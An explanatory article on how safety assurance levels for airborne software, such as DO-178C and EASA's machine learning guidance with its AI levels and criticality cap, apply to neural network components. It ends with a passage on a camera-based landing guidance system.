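# How safety rules for machine learning components scale with criticality and autonomy

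## What an assurance level is, and what learned components do to it

An assurance level is a grade that a safety standard gives to a system or one of its components. In most schemes, the grade depends on how much harm a failure could do, and it determines how much development and verification evidence the developer must produce before the component can enter service. Software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces needs far more evidence than software that dims the cabin lights. The aviation, car, rail and process industries all grade their software in a similar way.

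These schemes were developed for programs that people write line by line from written requirements. Engineers now also want to use machine learning components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to examples. When a neural network finds a runway in a camera image, for example, it uses a rule that nobody wrote down. Regulators and standards committees have to decide how the old grades apply to these components. The problem is easiest to see in civil aviation, where the schemes' logic is the most explicit and the debate is the oldest.

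### From hazard to level

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. The first version dates from 1982. DO-178B, a complete rewrite from 1992, added more software levels and tied them to the worst effect the software could have on the aircraft if it malfunctioned. DO-178C, finished in 2011, kept that structure.

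Aircraft developers determine the level before the software is developed, following a systems guideline called ARP4754B. According to a briefing on the standard by LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, they first analyse how each function of the aircraft could fail and what would follow. They rate the severity of each failure condition for the aircraft and the people in it, and the severity determines a design assurance level (DAL). They then allocate levels to the subsystems and to individual items of hardware and software. For instance, an airspeed display can go blank, or it can show a believable but wrong speed to both pilots at once. The second failure is worse, so software that could cause it takes its level from that failure.

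Failures fall into five severity categories. A catastrophic failure could kill many people and destroy the aircraft. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins and may seriously injure or kill a few occupants. A major one adds significantly to the crew's workload or may hurt passengers, and a minor one is a nuisance that the crew can handle. A failure in the fifth category has no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, another vendor of verification tools, maps the categories to probability targets, assurance levels and numbers of objectives. An objective is a numbered statement of what the developer must show.

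| Level | Worst failure condition | Probability target per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
| D | Minor | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | none | 0 |

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a maximum failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour reasonable when applied to a whole fleet. Its example is a fleet of a thousand aircraft that flies roughly 100 million hours over a thirty-year service life. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, there is still about a one in ten chance that a given failure happens somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

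### What each level adds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s guidance on DO-178C, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, says that an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The standard also describes activities for meeting the objectives, but developers may propose others. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* classifies 43 of the 71 objectives as verification.

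The clearest account of what separates the levels comes from Explicate '78, a project for the FAA, the American aviation regulator. In it, NASA researchers rewrote DO-178C, level by level, as explicit arguments.

Level D treats the program more or less as a closed box. The developer must show that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with what the system needs from the software, and can be traced to those needs. Tests must then show that the executable code meets the requirements, copes with abnormal inputs and is compatible with the computer that will run it. The developer must also do a good deal of supporting work, such as version control and problem reporting, because test results are of little use if nobody can tell which version of the code produced them.

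Level C adds 36 objectives and extends the checks to the software's internal workings. The developer must now write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly, and show that they refine the high-level ones and that the source code complies with them. Level C also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. The tests come from the requirements, and together they must execute every statement in the program. A statement that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that does something nobody asked for.

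Level B adds seven objectives. Three concern compatibility with the target computer, three concern whether requirements and code are verifiable, and the seventh is decision coverage, which requires tests to drive each branching point in the code both ways. The larger change is that more objectives must be met "with independence", which Ansys, a simulation software company, explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item being verified. The FAA report lists 13 objectives that gain this condition at Level B, including the compliance of source code with low-level requirements. Rapita Systems' count of independent objectives also rises by 13 from Level C to Level B, and by another 12 at Level A.

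Only two objectives are new at Level A. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter form of coverage that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision of the form "if P and Q", decision coverage needs two tests, one that makes the expression true and one that makes it false. MC/DC needs three: both true, only P false, and only Q false. In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with two for decision coverage and 2ⁿ for testing every combination. The other objective deals with compiler-generated machine code that nobody can trace back to a line of source.

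From level C to level A, the probability target in the table becomes 10,000 times stricter, while the number of objectives grows only from 62 to 71. The largest increase in objectives comes between D and C, when someone has to examine the inside of the program.

### Why the level is not a failure rate

DO-178C does not support reading the table to mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil airliners excludes software faults. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a relay wears out, but software fails when particular combinations of inputs trigger design faults that were there from the start. Software is given an assurance level instead of a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason for giving no guidance on methods that predict software reliability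 from development data: the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

The level is therefore a grade for the development process, and it is only as good as the safety assessment behind it, which lies outside DO-178C. The FAA report points out that the standard's argument for safety rests entirely on correctness. If the requirements contain everything that safety needs, then software that meets them is safe. If the assessors miss a hazard, or assign Level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, meeting every objective will not correct the error.

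Why not just test the software until the number is established? Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software with exactly that rate would have survived it only 5% of the time:

e^(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

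Three billion hours of testing would take about 342,000 years on one rig, or 342 years on a thousand rigs, and a single failure would make it take longer. The same calculation gives 30 million hours for the hazardous target and 300,000 hours for the major target, which a hundred rigs could complete in about four months. The required test time is therefore a severe obstacle at Levels A and B and a much smaller one at Level C, provided that the test inputs resemble real operation.

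The best-known version of this argument is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with ten thousand.

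Butler and Finelli then looked for ways round the problem. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the curve. They fitted such curves to six experimental programs and calculated that, if the trends continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, coincident errors were far more frequent than independence would predict. Without independence, the rate of joint failures has to be measured directly, which takes as long as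 testing a single program to the same target. If single versions fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and pairs at 10⁻⁷, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failures, and the testers will wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of surviving a thousand more. To give it an even chance of surviving another billion, the observer must have watched it run for a billion hours without failure or have a strong prior belief from another source. One possible source is the development method's record. If a method has succeeded *n*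 times out of *n*, their formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed next time. Ten successes in ten projects give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short.

### Whether stricter levels give safer software

If testing cannot establish the failure rate, the levels depend on the belief that more objectives and more independent checking leave fewer dangerous faults. That belief is plausible, but nobody has shown how much difference the extra objectives make, let alone that failures fall in proportion to the targets.

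Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, call reliance on such standards an experiment without a plan, in which developers build the software and find out afterwards whether it was safe. They grant that aviation software has an excellent record, but do not think it settles whether the standards work. Careful companies may produce safe software and also comply with standards, without the compliance causing the safety. Many applications have too few operating hours to show how often very rare events occur, and assessors differ in strictness. A standard that worked for older, simpler systems may also work less well for new ones. The researchers behind the FAA report found a related gap in the text itself. When they tried to write down why a given set of objectives is enough for a given level, they found a stated reason in only a few places. Elsewhere they had to write, in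 effect, that meeting the objectives is sufficient because those are the objectives for that level.

Some defenders of DO-178B argued that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the standard was right to certify software without a demonstration. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) were reasonably unpersuaded, since the impossibility of one kind of proof does not show that a substitute is good enough. They also complained that after two decades of use there was still little hard evidence about which practices work.

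Littlewood and Strigini treat good practices such as reviews, proofs and coverage analysis, which aim to remove faults altogether, as evidence about the probability that software has no dangerous fault. They call this its probability of perfection. These practices don't directly show how often faulty software would fail. If engineers can justify 90% confidence that a program is free of catastrophic faults, the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe is at most 10%, however many hours the fleet flies. That is about the same lifetime risk as the 10⁻⁹ target gave for a thousand aircraft. But if the program does have such a fault, its failure rate could be anything.

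On this view it makes sense to rank the levels, since each step up gives more grounds for thinking that the faults are gone, but not to assign ratios between them. No evidence supports the claim that Level A software fails a hundred times less often than Level B. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard may also help in more modest ways, by keeping incompetent developers out of the market or giving certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design.

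### What a neural network breaks

Despite these doubts, conventional programs have the great advantage that their makers can say what each part is for. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, describes what happens when makers can no longer do this.

Requirements are the first thing to break down when a component is learned. "Detect the runway" works as a high-level requirement, but nobody can refine it into low-level requirements that would tell a programmer how to recognise a runway from its pixels. The training examples take the place of those low-level requirements. If they include no wet runways at dusk, the specification is incomplete, and a reviewer can't find the gap by looking for a missing sentence.

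Learned components also lose traceability. A trained network consists of a simple program and a very large table of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. No single weight implements a requirement or has a meaning that people can read. The code that multiplies and adds the weights may be correct, with every line traced and reviewed, and the network may still mistake a motorway for a runway.

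Structural coverage fails because a neural network makes it too easy to achieve. In an ordinary program, different inputs take different paths, so a path that no test has taken shows a gap in the testing. A typical network puts every input through the same layers of arithmetic. Even where the code contains a branch, such as the common rule that sets negative values to zero, one image sends thousands of values down both sides. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The coverage criteria that help to distinguish Levels C, B and A therefore stop doing so, since a badly trained network meets them as easily as a good one.

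Developers also have to show that the network behaves acceptably on inputs unlike those in its training set, and small changes to an input can sometimes change the output substantially. They train the network on powerful computers and then run it on a small avionics processor with different software, and the two systems may produce slightly different outputs.

Level D is affected least, because it requires little about the inside of the program. The requirements that Level C adds are affected most. A network has to be judged largely by its performance on test data, so the earlier arithmetic applies again. If a network handles *N* independent test images without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*N* per image. For a million images, that is 3 × 10⁻⁶. A camera system that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 in an hour, so the bound is about one error every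 ten hours. This overstates the problem for the whole system, because successive images are not independent and a sensible design will not let one bad image endanger the aircraft. Still, the bound is four orders of magnitude above even the target for major failures, and inspecting the code can no longer provide much of the missing confidence.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined how well aviation's existing software, hardware and system standards fit a typical machine learning project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both this review and an earlier industry study concluded that traditional methods alone do not give enough confidence.

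The proposed remedy is learning assurance. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that justify adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and it must generalise, which means performing well on unseen data. Learning assurance applies to the machine learning constituent, which is the trained model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. Treating these as one unit makes sense because a change in how the software crops or rescales an image can worsen a network's performance even if its weights stay the same.

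Learning assurance replaces the lost evidence with other kinds of evidence. The developer of a network traces each version of the model back through its training run to the data, instead of tracing code to requirements as in conventional software, and shows that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled. Tests on data that were not used in training serve some of the purposes of requirements-based tests. The developer must also show that the trained model keeps its performance on the computer that will run it.

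Much of this depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work. For a runway detector, the ODD might specify the range of distances and approach angles, the types of runway, the light and the visibility. Without an ODD to compare it against, nobody can judge whether a dataset is complete. The evidence also applies only within the ODD. In discussions with industry, the FAA has described a model's output inside the ODD as intended behaviour and its output outside the ODD as unintended behaviour, so the surrounding system needs a way to detect when the model is operating outside it.

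Even with learning assurance, the grade is not a measured failure rate. Learning assurance is still assurance of a process, and it has a much shorter record than the process it supplements. A standard that grades it must specify what sets the grade and what the grade changes. In airborne software, severity alone sets the grade, and a network that could destroy an aircraft is as dangerous as a hand-written program that could. But EASA also sorts applications by how people and the AI share decisions, and developers of frontier AI models start from what a model is capable of doing. Under DO-178C, the grade changes which objectives apply and who must check them. If a network passes the coverage tests for Level A as easily as those for Level C, the standard has to require something else at the higher grade, such as better data, a narrower domain or an independent monitor, or keep the network out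 of that function.

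## EASA's two-way table of objectives

EASA grades machine learning applications on two scales. The first is the assurance level, which reflects the harm that a failure could do and is the only scale DO-178C uses to grade software. The second is the AI level, which describes how people and the system share decisions. EASA combines them in chapter D of *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the second issue of a concept paper, published in March 2024. Most of the chapter is a table of more than 120 objectives, with marks that show which applicants have to meet each one.

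EASA wrote the concept paper to show manufacturers and operators early what it was likely to expect. The paper is not law, but EASA can bring its objectives into an individual certification project. It covers supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for every training example, and begins to address unsupervised learning, in which the training data contain no answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own trial and error. It also leaves out models that keep learning in service, so a developer has to freeze the model before EASA approves it.

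### Who decides and who can override

EASA based its AI levels on a model of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The model divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. A system that only helps to gather or analyse information is near the bottom of EASA's scale. The level rises as the system takes over deciding and acting, and rises further as people lose the ability to intervene.

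| AI level | Who decides | What a person can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody; the output is not linked to a decision | No user deals with the system directly | Background analysis of sensor data |
| 1A | The user, with better information | Everything | Predictions added to a display |
| 1B | The user, with options from the system | Everything | A suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | The user, or the system under the user's direction | Every decision and action | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
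| 2B | The user and the system together | Every action | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | The system | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert | A drone fleet with one remote supervisor |
| 3B | The system | Nothing | An operation with no user involved |

EASA added Level 0 later. The 2024 paper starts at Level 1A, but a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) also lists Level 0, which covers automated information work with no direct user and no link to decision-making.

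At 2A the user can cross-check every decision and interrupt every action. If the system decides to continue with an automatic landing, for instance, the pilot can still choose to go around. At 2B the system takes some decisions on its own, and the user and the system keep a shared picture of the situation and redistribute tasks as they go. The user can still interrupt any action. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. At 3A the user no longer has this general power to interrupt. A person supervising a fleet of drones, for example, steps in when an alert comes, and only when safety or security requires it.

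A system gets one AI level, the highest that any of its functions reaches. The level stays the same in operation, even if the system switches to a less capable mode. EASA warns applicants against splitting the system into small functions before they classify it. Almost any system has internal functions that no user is meant to oversee, and classifying these separately would give too high a level. When in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

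The boundary between 1B and 2A is somewhat unclear. Suppose a system suggests a radio frequency and retunes the radio once the pilot presses a button to accept. In one passage, EASA writes that the user carries out all actions at Level 1, which would exclude this system. In a note elsewhere, EASA allows automatic action at Level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the classification, which would make the system 1B. But EASA also places a system at 2A if it automatically carries out the user's decision. Under the rule for doubtful cases, the system is then 2A, and the developer has to meet every objective that starts at that level.

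### How to read the table

Each row of the table is one objective, and the five columns are assurance levels. For aircraft, these are design assurance levels A to D, and level E has no column. Ground services such as air traffic management use two other scales, software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 to 4 and assurance levels (AL) 1 to 5, where 1 is the strictest.

The key gives three marks for the assurance level. They mean that the applicant should satisfy the objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. Four other marks show whether the objective applies from AI level 1A up, from 1B up, from 2A up, or at 2B only.

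An applicant first classifies the system, say at 1B, and carries out a safety assessment, which might put it at level C. The applicant then works down the level C column, skipping objectives that start at 2A. For the rest, the marks in the column show which are optional, which the applicant has to meet, and which also need independent checking.

The AI level determines whether an objective applies, and the assurance level determines how strictly. Because all four AI marks include 2B, every objective that applies to a less autonomous system also applies to a 2B system at the same assurance level. In this key, only the assurance level can add the independence condition. Some objectives also carry a suffix that limits them to supervised or unsupervised learning, and some aviation domains may scale the information security objectives further by a separate security assurance level.

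EASA groups the objectives into four blocks. Twenty-one belong to the trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Another 63 belong to AI assurance, which covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and investigators, and data recording. About 40 deal with human factors, and two deal with leftover risk. These objectives add to conventional software assurance, because the ordinary code and hardware around the model must still meet the existing standards.

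Five objectives show how differently the scales bear on different kinds of evidence.

SA-01 calls for a safety assessment of every AI-based system and subsystem. It is part of the trustworthiness analysis, which EASA requires in full for any application, so it applies even when the AI level or assurance level is low. EASA has since become more selective about the ethics part of the analysis. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, mark some ethics objectives as starting at Level 1 and others at Level 2.

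LM-04 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In a simple textbook version, a developer picks one model out of *M* possible ones and trains it on *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

A small network with a million 8-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln *M* is about 5.5 million. With a million training images, the margin is about 1.67. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 28 billion images. Sharper methods exist, but the example shows why this objective is among the hardest. Under a companion objective, LM-14, the developer checks the bound on test data. The trained model is then fixed, so *M* is 1, and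 with a million test images the margin at 95% confidence shrinks to about 0.0012. That is useful, though still far above aviation's targets. These objectives depend on the assurance level, not on who acts on the model's output.

Under EXP-05, the product itself should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the limits, in both range and distribution, for which the developer has guaranteed its performance. For example, a camera system trained in daylight should detect that it is operating at night. Like LM-04, this monitoring is useful whoever makes the decision, though a warning is more useful if someone can act on it.

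EXP-12 covers explanations that should let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. For example, a pilot who sees a suggested radio frequency might need to know which sector the aircraft is about to enter. At Level 0 there would be no user to receive the explanation, however critical the output.

HF-09 lies furthest towards the autonomous end. Under HF-09, a system should be able to change the division of tasks with its user at short notice and accept changes the user makes. EASA partly defines 2B by this ability, and a system that only suggests frequencies has no such division to change. Several neighbouring objectives cover conversation, including one that systems using spoken natural language should detect when the user may have misunderstood them. A developer could meet all of these objectives without showing anything about how often the underlying model is wrong.

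### Authority and harm

EASA calls the AI level "rather independent from the criticality of the application" and mentions a safety-critical Level 1A application. An airspeed display makes no decisions, but a misleading one can cause a crash. If a neural network computed the airspeed, its developer could skip the objectives on shared decisions because of the low AI level, but would have to meet all the others as strictly as the assurance level required. Conversely, a system could control the cabin heating without human help and never endanger a passenger.

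The two scales are not fully separate, which justifies the word "rather". The severity of a failure depends partly on what the crew can do about it. A wrong action may count as a major failure if a pilot can interrupt it, but as a catastrophic one if nobody can. A developer who removes the override can therefore raise both grades at once.

A second scale is still useful because grading by harm alone would give the developers of a level D adviser and a level D virtual co-pilot the same list of objectives. The two systems could cause equally little harm, but only the co-pilot can misinterpret a spoken instruction or leave its user unsure who is flying.

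The AI level has a weakness: it reflects the authority that designers gave the system, which may differ from the authority it has in practice. A pilot who has accepted a thousand good suggestions may stop checking them. The system then effectively makes the decisions, but its level stays at 1B. Two of EASA's objectives, ET-02 and ET-08, deal with over-reliance and with users losing their skills. In 2026 EASA wrote that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough, and that assurance effort should match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". Reliance is a better measure than formal authority, but it is hard to establish before the system has users.

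### The cap on criticality

The table has columns for the highest assurance levels, but EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only if the ML constituent contains no items at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3. IDAL is the design assurance level of a single hardware or software item. EASA says it set this limit because there is little operating experience with the guidance and because some of the hardest objectives for the highest levels still lack an agreed way to comply with them. For unsupervised learning, where methods such as generalisation bounds are even less mature, it will accept only the lowest levels in the table.

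| Aircraft | Ground, SWAL scale | Ground, AL scale | Open to supervised learning | Open to unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL A | SWAL 1 | AL 1 | None | None |
| DAL B | no equivalent | AL 2 | None | None |
| DAL C | SWAL 2 | AL 3 | DAL C only | None |
| no equivalent | SWAL 3 | AL 4 | Both | None |
| DAL D | SWAL 4 | AL 5 | All | All |

The row for DAL C is odd because an airborne item at DAL C may go ahead, while ground items at SWAL 2 and AL 3 may not, even though EASA puts all three levels in one column of its table and gives them the same marks for every objective. This is unlikely to be a slip in a single sentence, because EASA states the limit in the same terms in both the introduction and chapter D.

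EASA does not explain the difference. It may have excluded SWAL 2 because the SWAL scale has no grade corresponding to DAL B. If SWAL 2 covers some software that would rank as B on an aircraft, a cautious regulator might exclude the whole grade. That would not explain the exclusion of AL 3, since the AL scale has a separate grade, AL 2, corresponding to DAL B. EASA may also be more worried about ground systems, where one error can affect many aircraft, or it may have drawn up the columns and the cap separately. As the text stands, two developers could have to provide the same evidence, but EASA would consider only the airborne product.

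Along with the cap, EASA bans lowering the assurance level of items inside ML constituents. In conventional systems, developers can often lower an item's level if the architecture protects against its failure. For example, if a catastrophe requires two independent items to fail, level A may be unnecessary for either one. Without the ban, a developer could place a neural network beside an independent conventional system, argue that the network's failure alone would do less harm, and lower the network's level from B to C, just under the cap.

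EASA promises to revisit these limits once it has experience with machine learning, but that experience will come from the lower levels. By the earlier arithmetic, supporting the target at level B takes a hundred times as many failure-free hours as supporting the target at level C. A good record at level C would show that developers can carry out the process, but it would have to be very long to show that the products are fit for level B. ED-324/ARP6983, the draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation, also stops at level C.

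### When the evidence falls short

Even under the cap, some developers will not be able to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability, because nobody can fully inspect a large network. EASA has two safety risk mitigation (SRM) objectives for these cases, SRM-01 and SRM-02.

Under SRM-01, once the applicant has defined the work for all the other blocks, it has to judge whether the coverage of the learning assurance and explainability objectives is sufficient. If it isn't, the system needs an additional layer of protection. In making this judgement, the applicant also has to consider any in-service experience and, once again, the AI level and the criticality of the constituent. A higher AI level or criticality makes extra protection more likely to be necessary.

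Under SRM-02, the applicant puts the protection in place. A monitor might check the ML constituent's output, disable the AI-based system when the output looks wrong, and hand over to a conventional backup. Where appropriate, users might also be able to switch the function off so that false outputs don't distract them. The safety assessment must also cover the new protection, and may require the monitor and backup to be independent of the ML constituent.

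Suppose a constituent produces a dangerous output once in a thousand hours, and a monitor misses one such output in a hundred. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the constituent's errors, a dangerous output gets through once in 100,000 hours, which is the target for major failures. The calculation doesn't hold if the two fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Fog, for instance, could confuse both the constituent and the monitor. When developers use machine learning because no conventional program does the job, the backup may also be able to do no more than stop the function safely.

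EASA lets this protection make up for partial coverage of learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. Because of the ban on reductions, a good monitor does not lower the constituent's assurance level either. This is sensible because it prevents a developer from using one safeguard both to excuse missing evidence and to reduce the amount of evidence required. The weakness is that EASA wants the protection to match the remaining risk, including what is unknown, but gives no rule for sizing a safeguard against something unknown, so two competent assessors could easily reach different answers.

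### From guidance to rules

Part of the pressure to turn the guidance into rules comes from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies only in part to products such as cars, trains and civil aircraft, and relies on each sector's laws to take up its requirements. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA therefore has to incorporate the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. These requirements cover subjects such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

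These requirements are the same for every system classed as high-risk, with no gradation like EASA's five columns. EASA has to fit them into a scheme that is less demanding for level D items than for level A items. A later amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk safety components in products to August 2028, but in aviation the timing depends mostly on how quickly EASA finishes its own rules.

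EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, is based on the 2024 concept paper. It divides the work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, changes to the rules for the domains named in Article 108, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of texts to amend has 17 entries, from airworthiness and air traffic management to ground handling.

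EASA proposed the general framework first, on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It describes the framework as a set of detailed specifications that should maintain the current level of safety. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the framework covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second NPA was to apply it to individual aviation domains in 2026.

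The proposal keeps both scales and a limit on criticality. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements. It also says that the limit on criticality applies initially and that the framework bars continuous learning in safety-related systems. Low-risk applications are meant to move faster.

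The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the same magazine that it wants human operators to remain the sole decision-making authority. It also warned against rules that could be read as granting AI systems even limited operational authority where safety is critical. Taken literally, this position would rule out 2B, where the user has only partial authority, and any 2A system that takes decisions itself. It would still allow 2A systems that only carry out a pilot's decisions. EASA would presumably reply that at Level 2 the user keeps full oversight and remains accountable. But accountability does not help a pilot who has too few seconds to notice a bad decision, so the association is right to object.

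The association also wants AI systems certified to the same standards as any other aviation system, and considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical use. The principle is reasonable but difficult to apply, because passing DO-178C's coverage tests shows little about a neural network. "The same standards" therefore has to mean the same confidence, reached with different evidence. EASA already limits criticality more strictly for machine learning than for ordinary software, which can be certified up to level A. The pilots also want manufacturers barred from using pilots' operational data for commercial gain, and want such data used only with pilots' collective consent.

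While the NPA was still in progress, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit knowledge base. This extends only the AI scale, because the guidance already covered the highest assurance level.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online essay on the opening chapters of Issue 3, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a human monitor. This second system could override the one it oversees, and it would need its own assurance level. The essay also reports that large language models now fall within the guidance and that off-the-shelf models face strict limits on criticality.

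The most important change for the grading is what EASA calls net safety benefit. According to the essay, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. An EASA board would decide, no reduction would be possible for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system could go below a set floor. This would depart from the 2024 ban on reductions. If the cap for aircraft stays at C, a function that would normally rank as B might be reduced to C and allowed.

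There is a good argument for the idea. Certification traditionally considers the harm that a system's failures could do but not the accidents it prevents, so it can keep out a system that would save lives. But the benefit is hard to prove. If a type of accident happens once in ten million flight hours and an AI system would prevent half of them, the system reduces accidents overall only if it causes fewer than one in 20 million hours. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 60 million hours without the system causing one, or around 18 years of flying for Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of a thousand aircraft. Issue 3 would let developers collect experience in "shadow operations", which will help, but slowly. A board that grants reductions sooner will be relying on its judgement of the failure rate, even though assurance levels were meant to avoid the need to estimate it.

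None of this was final on 10 September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the NPA had closed in March but that EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal. Industry does not seem to be waiting for the upper AI levels. One of the ten finalists in an EASA competition that week helps crews compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. If he is right, EASA has until about 2035 to work out the upper half of the AI scale, and the limits on criticality will matter much sooner.

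## Camera-based landing guidance graded on both axes

While EASA was still writing its objectives, it tried them on several industry projects. One was a visual landing system from Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, which helps the pilot of a small aircraft line up with a runway. EASA and Daedalean published two reports on the work, both titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). According to Aviation Today (2021), the first report, in 2020, established that neural networks in safety-critical avionics are technically feasible, and the second, in May 2021, added more on how to develop and verify them. Daedalean also tested the system with the FAA in Florida, on two flights with eighteen approaches. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the flights and the safety analysis.

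The CoDANN reports introduced the W-shaped process, which EASA adopted for learning assurance. Engineers usually draw avionics development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. The W adds a second dip for learning. Developers collect and check the data, train the model and verify it, then move it to the flight computer and verify it again there.

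### What the system does

The system's only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. The system works by day, on hard-surface runways, in weather clear enough to fly by sight. One network finds the runway and crops the picture around it. A second network takes the crop, a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, and returns six numbers that describe the runway's shape and position in the picture, and an uncertainty estimate for each.

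The rest is conventional software. A fixed formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and a filter smooths the result over time. The display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does. It also shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the network found, so the pilot can check them by eye. If the uncertainty is high, or the image is too unlike the training data, the design calls for the system to switch off its guidance.

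EASA puts the system at AI level 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting any action. This is debatable because EASA's list of functions includes one that signals when the pilot should abort a landing, and EASA assigns that function to the subsystem that contains the networks. Advice to abort is a suggestion for action, and the function with the highest level sets the level of the whole system, which points to 1B.

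### The same system on both sides of the cap

The assurance level is even less settled. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse three functions: detecting the runway, guiding the aircraft, and monitoring the system's own health. Losing the guidance is a minor failure because the pilot lands by eye. Mistaking something else for a runway is also minor because the pilot can see the mistake in the enlarged picture. They rate the worst cases, wrong guidance that looks right and a complete loss of monitoring, as major. Detection therefore gets level D, and guidance and monitoring get level C.

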